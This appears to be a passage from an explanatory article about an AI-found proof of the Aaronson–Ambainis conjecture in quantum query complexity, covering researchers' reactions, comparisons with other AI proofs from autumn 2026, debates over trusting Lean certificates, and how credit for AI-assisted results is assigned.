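Aaronson wrote in his post about the proof that the conjecture "would finally answer" Fortnow and Rogers's question, but two days later Blanc and colleagues wrote that the question was still open. They mean different things by an answer. Because of the theorem, researchers can't expect to find a problem that is easy for quantum computers and classically hard on a substantial share of inputs, unless they also prove a separation in the ordinary world. But BPP and BQP require an algorithm to work on every input, so they could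 still differ because of a problem on which classical computers fail only rarely.

There are 2ⁿ questions of length n, and each can direct the quantum computer to a different part of the oracle. With so many parts, patterns with probability as low as about 2⁻ⁿ will occur in some of them by chance. A simulation that works on every question would have to handle these patterns, so it could fail on at most a fraction of about 2⁻ⁿ of all oracles. The number of queries in PSI's bound grows as 1/δ⁸, where δ is the permitted fraction of failures. For δ = 2⁻ⁿ, this factor is 2^(8n), which is exponential in n.

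The pattern in Simon's problem can't be used to exploit this weakness. A table of N bits contains the pattern by chance with probability about 2^(−N/2), so among 2ⁿ tables it is likely to occur only if N is at most about 2n, and a classical computer can read all of a table that short. A counterexample would need a pattern that is common enough to occur by chance in a much longer stretch of the oracle, but regular enough for a quantum algorithm to exploit.

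A simulation whose number of queries depended on log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ would rule out such patterns, because log(1/δ) is only about n when δ is 2⁻ⁿ. Blanc and colleagues have proved a bound of this form for quantum algorithms with a fixed number of rounds. The stronger conjecture in the table would imply such a bound for quantum algorithms in general, but PSI's theorem does not settle that conjecture.

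## How did Scott Aaronson and other researchers respond?

Two days after PSI's announcement, Aaronson wrote that he believed the proof, although he had not yet understood it. He was glad that the conjecture was true and disappointed that people hadn't proved it first. Blanc and colleagues, who had read the proof in advance, called it a huge result. By 10 November, specialists had written an exposition and a shorter proof, whereas even experts found some other AI proofs from that autumn hard to read.

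### Aaronson's post

Open problems were being solved so quickly in November 2026 that Aaronson no longer tried to blog about all of them, but he did write about the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on 8 November. By then he had kept PSI's secret for several weeks and had put the company in touch with Blanc and colleagues.

Aaronson relied on the Lean certificate and on the experts who had understood the proof, and remarked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. In 2019, he had read Keller and Klein's proof himself and missed the flaw in it.

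Aaronson described his feelings as mixed. He was satisfied that the conjecture had turned out to be true, and joked that people should listen to his predictions more. He was awestruck by what AI could now do, and disappointed that "humans didn't get to snag this conjecture before the robots did". He was also tired, because solutions to old problems were arriving faster than anyone could digest them.

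The post ends with congratulations to Turturean, Halverson, PSI and Claude, without dividing the credit between them.

### Would people have proved it anyway?

Aaronson thinks that people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. Earlier work supports his view, since several of the proof's ideas were already in print and researchers were still proving new special cases in August and September 2026.

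The experience of Huffstutler and colleagues is harder to interpret because their approach lacked only the certificate-influence inequality, but that was probably the hardest part, and they had not found a substitute after four months of work with ChatGPT 5.6 and 6. Researchers working on the conjecture were already using AI, so a later proof would probably have involved it too.

Aaronson was also surprised that the conjecture was missing from the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October, since several of them came from the same area. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) calls one of these a favourite problem of his since 1998. The result is that, for some yes-or-no questions without a promise, a randomized classical algorithm needs nearly the fourth power of the number of queries a quantum algorithm needs. Researchers already knew that the exponent could not be larger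 than 4.

Aaronson asked whether the conjecture was really so much harder than the problems in the release. Huffstutler and colleagues spent four months with ChatGPT, which suggests that the conjecture was hard for OpenAI's models, although the company may have used stronger ones for its release.

### Researchers who had worked on the conjecture

In a comment that PSI published with the announcement, Blanc and colleagues called the proof "a huge result" with important implications for which problems allow quantum speedups. They also described the conjecture as decades old, which fits the question about random oracles that Aaronson worked on around 1999 better than the 2008 statement about polynomials.

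PSI chose which comment to publish, so a favourable one was to be expected. But Blanc and colleagues knew the problem well, and they had some reason to be unenthusiastic, because the new theorem superseded part of what they had proved in August. They still spent time rewriting the proof so that other specialists could read it. In their exposition, they write that all the key ideas come from the original proof.

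Huffstutler and colleagues wrote a shorter proof in response, and Ashley Montanaro asked the question that led to its appendix. As of early December 2026, Andris Ambainis does not appear to have commented publicly.

Aaronson wrote that he was "both proud and sorry" that some experts and graduate students had built their research programmes around the conjecture. The proof made Lovett and Zhang's plan more important, and PSI credited both with ideas in its announcement. Results that established the conjecture for special classes of polynomials, such as Montanaro's from 2012 and Ivanisvili's from September 2026, lost part of their purpose because the theorem now covers every class, though their methods may still give better bounds for those classes.

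In the trade publication The Quantum Insider, Swayne cautioned that the theorem doesn't limit total computing time or determine the commercial value of quantum computers. He also saw a practical benefit in how it directs researchers towards problems with helpful structure. This benefit is probably small, since few researchers had expected the excluded speedups to exist.

### How the Unique Games proof compares

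The best-known result in OpenAI's October release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than the standard method gives, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Like PSI's proof, this one came with a Lean certificate. But on 7 October, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood it, or almost any of the other proofs in the release.

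Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. Her first impression, which she sent him on the night of the release, was that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out using that work in this way. She had to ask OpenAI's Astra model what one central construction was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

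Twelve days after the release, Gasarch (2026) wrote in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most of the papers, and perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow, who had posed the random-oracle question with John Rogers in 1998, asked Claude for a better version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. He expected that people would eventually understand the proofs and write enlightening accounts of them, but that this would take time.

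By contrast, Aaronson could link to a human-written exposition of PSI's proof within three days of the announcement. This comparison makes PSI's proof look somewhat easier to understand than it was, because Blanc and colleagues had seen it in advance. The work of Huffstutler and colleagues is a better test. Four days after the paper became public, they understood its main inequality well enough to prove a special case in a few pages, though they also had a head start because their own approach was closely related.

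Several differences made PSI's proof easier to absorb:

- PSI released one result, so specialists didn't have to divide their attention among hundreds of papers.
- Turturean edited the model's draft himself, and outside experts commented on the proof before the announcement.
- The proof takes about 60 pages and uses familiar tools. The Lean version of the Unique Games proof has 475 files, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the new techniques in OpenAI's release.
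- Blanc and colleagues could connect each step to earlier research. Moshkovitz thought that the Unique Games proof relied on a bizarre new error-correcting code, built by a complicated recursion and unlike the codes that researchers in the area normally use.

The Unique Games proof contains less new mathematics than its number of files suggests. *What the Machine Invented* explains that some of the files prove older theorems that the argument needs, including the PCP theorem, a fundamental result about proofs that a reader can check by looking at only a few bits. The new construction also allows the proof to use an existing theorem unchanged. Moshkovitz suspected that a more natural proof might exist, and thought that people had a lot to learn from this one.

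### Other AI proofs of the autumn

People quickly simplified both PSI's proof and the first proof of the Komlós conjecture. The Komlós conjecture states that there is a fixed number K such that, given any number of vectors of length at most 1, we can choose a plus or minus sign for each vector so that every coordinate of the sum stays between −K and K. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) traces what happened after the first proof, which involved an AI agent called Odin. That proof was technical and gave K ≈ 7.5, and a second AI-assisted proof lowered K to about 6.9.

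Much of the advanced mathematics was needed only for the best value of K, and Bandeira wrote up a simplified version. Blanc and colleagues similarly accepted weaker exponents in exchange for a simpler argument. Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture, and Bansal explained a third, algorithmic proof by comparing it with earlier attempts.

Other proofs are far too long for this treatment, at least in their original form. Many AI proofs are too big for people to digest, according to The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026). An extreme case is the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge obtained it with Anthropic models, and Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that its Lean code is 17.4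 million lines long. Reading the code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

As more such proofs appeared, Aaronson came to accept them on less evidence. On 8 November he had cited both Lean and human readers as evidence. By 25 November, after further proofs about matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, he wrote that he assumed any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic to be correct unless he learned otherwise. He thought understanding the solutions might take years. He also noted that the old questions were getting answered without the slow accumulation of clues that researchers were used to.

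Some people trust Lean certificates less. Gasarch thinks that Lean has a good track record but that mathematics is in "uncharted territory", because a formal statement can differ from the theorem its author intended. He cites the physicist and blogger Peter Woit as a sceptic, and a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that a formalisation doesn't match the proof it's meant to represent. Aaronson is impatient with people who use such small discrepancies to deny that AI is solving the problems. This disagreement matters less for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, because anyone who distrusts Lean can read the exposition or the short proof instead.

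### Who gets the credit?

Researchers differ in how they credit the proof's discovery. Blanc and colleagues write that Turturean discovered it using PSI's research system and a non-public Anthropic model. Huffstutler and colleagues refer to "Turturean's proof" and "Turturean's certificate inequality". PSI's announcement says that the research system found the proof, and the title of Aaronson's post credits AI. Turturean's paper has a single human author, but its disclosure states that AI models produced the mathematical statements.

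The convention of naming a theorem after the paper's author works badly here because it credits Turturean with an inequality that he says a model produced, and it hides the work he did. The disclosure describes who did what more accurately than any of the short descriptions.

Other authors have faced the same problem. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points, a question that had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas entirely, with minimal intellectual intervention from them. Khanna, Putterman and Song then verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

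Priority has become a concern as well. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own because of rumours that an AI proof was coming. PSI's embargo gave experts time to read the proof before the announcement, but during those weeks Huffstutler and colleagues were still searching for an ingredient that PSI already had. They don't complain about this in their paper.

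If AI systems produce more of the proofs, explaining them will become a larger share of mathematicians' work. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) argues that the real goal of mathematics is human understanding, and that proofs, which have always been a proxy for it, are a worse proxy when a machine can produce them without that understanding. Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit traditionally given to proofs of open problems.

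The exposition by Blanc and colleagues is a good example of work that would benefit. It relates each step of the proof to earlier research and explains why simpler approaches fail, but it contains no new theorem of comparable importance. The authors don't intend to publish it at a conference or in a journal, where researchers normally earn recognition.
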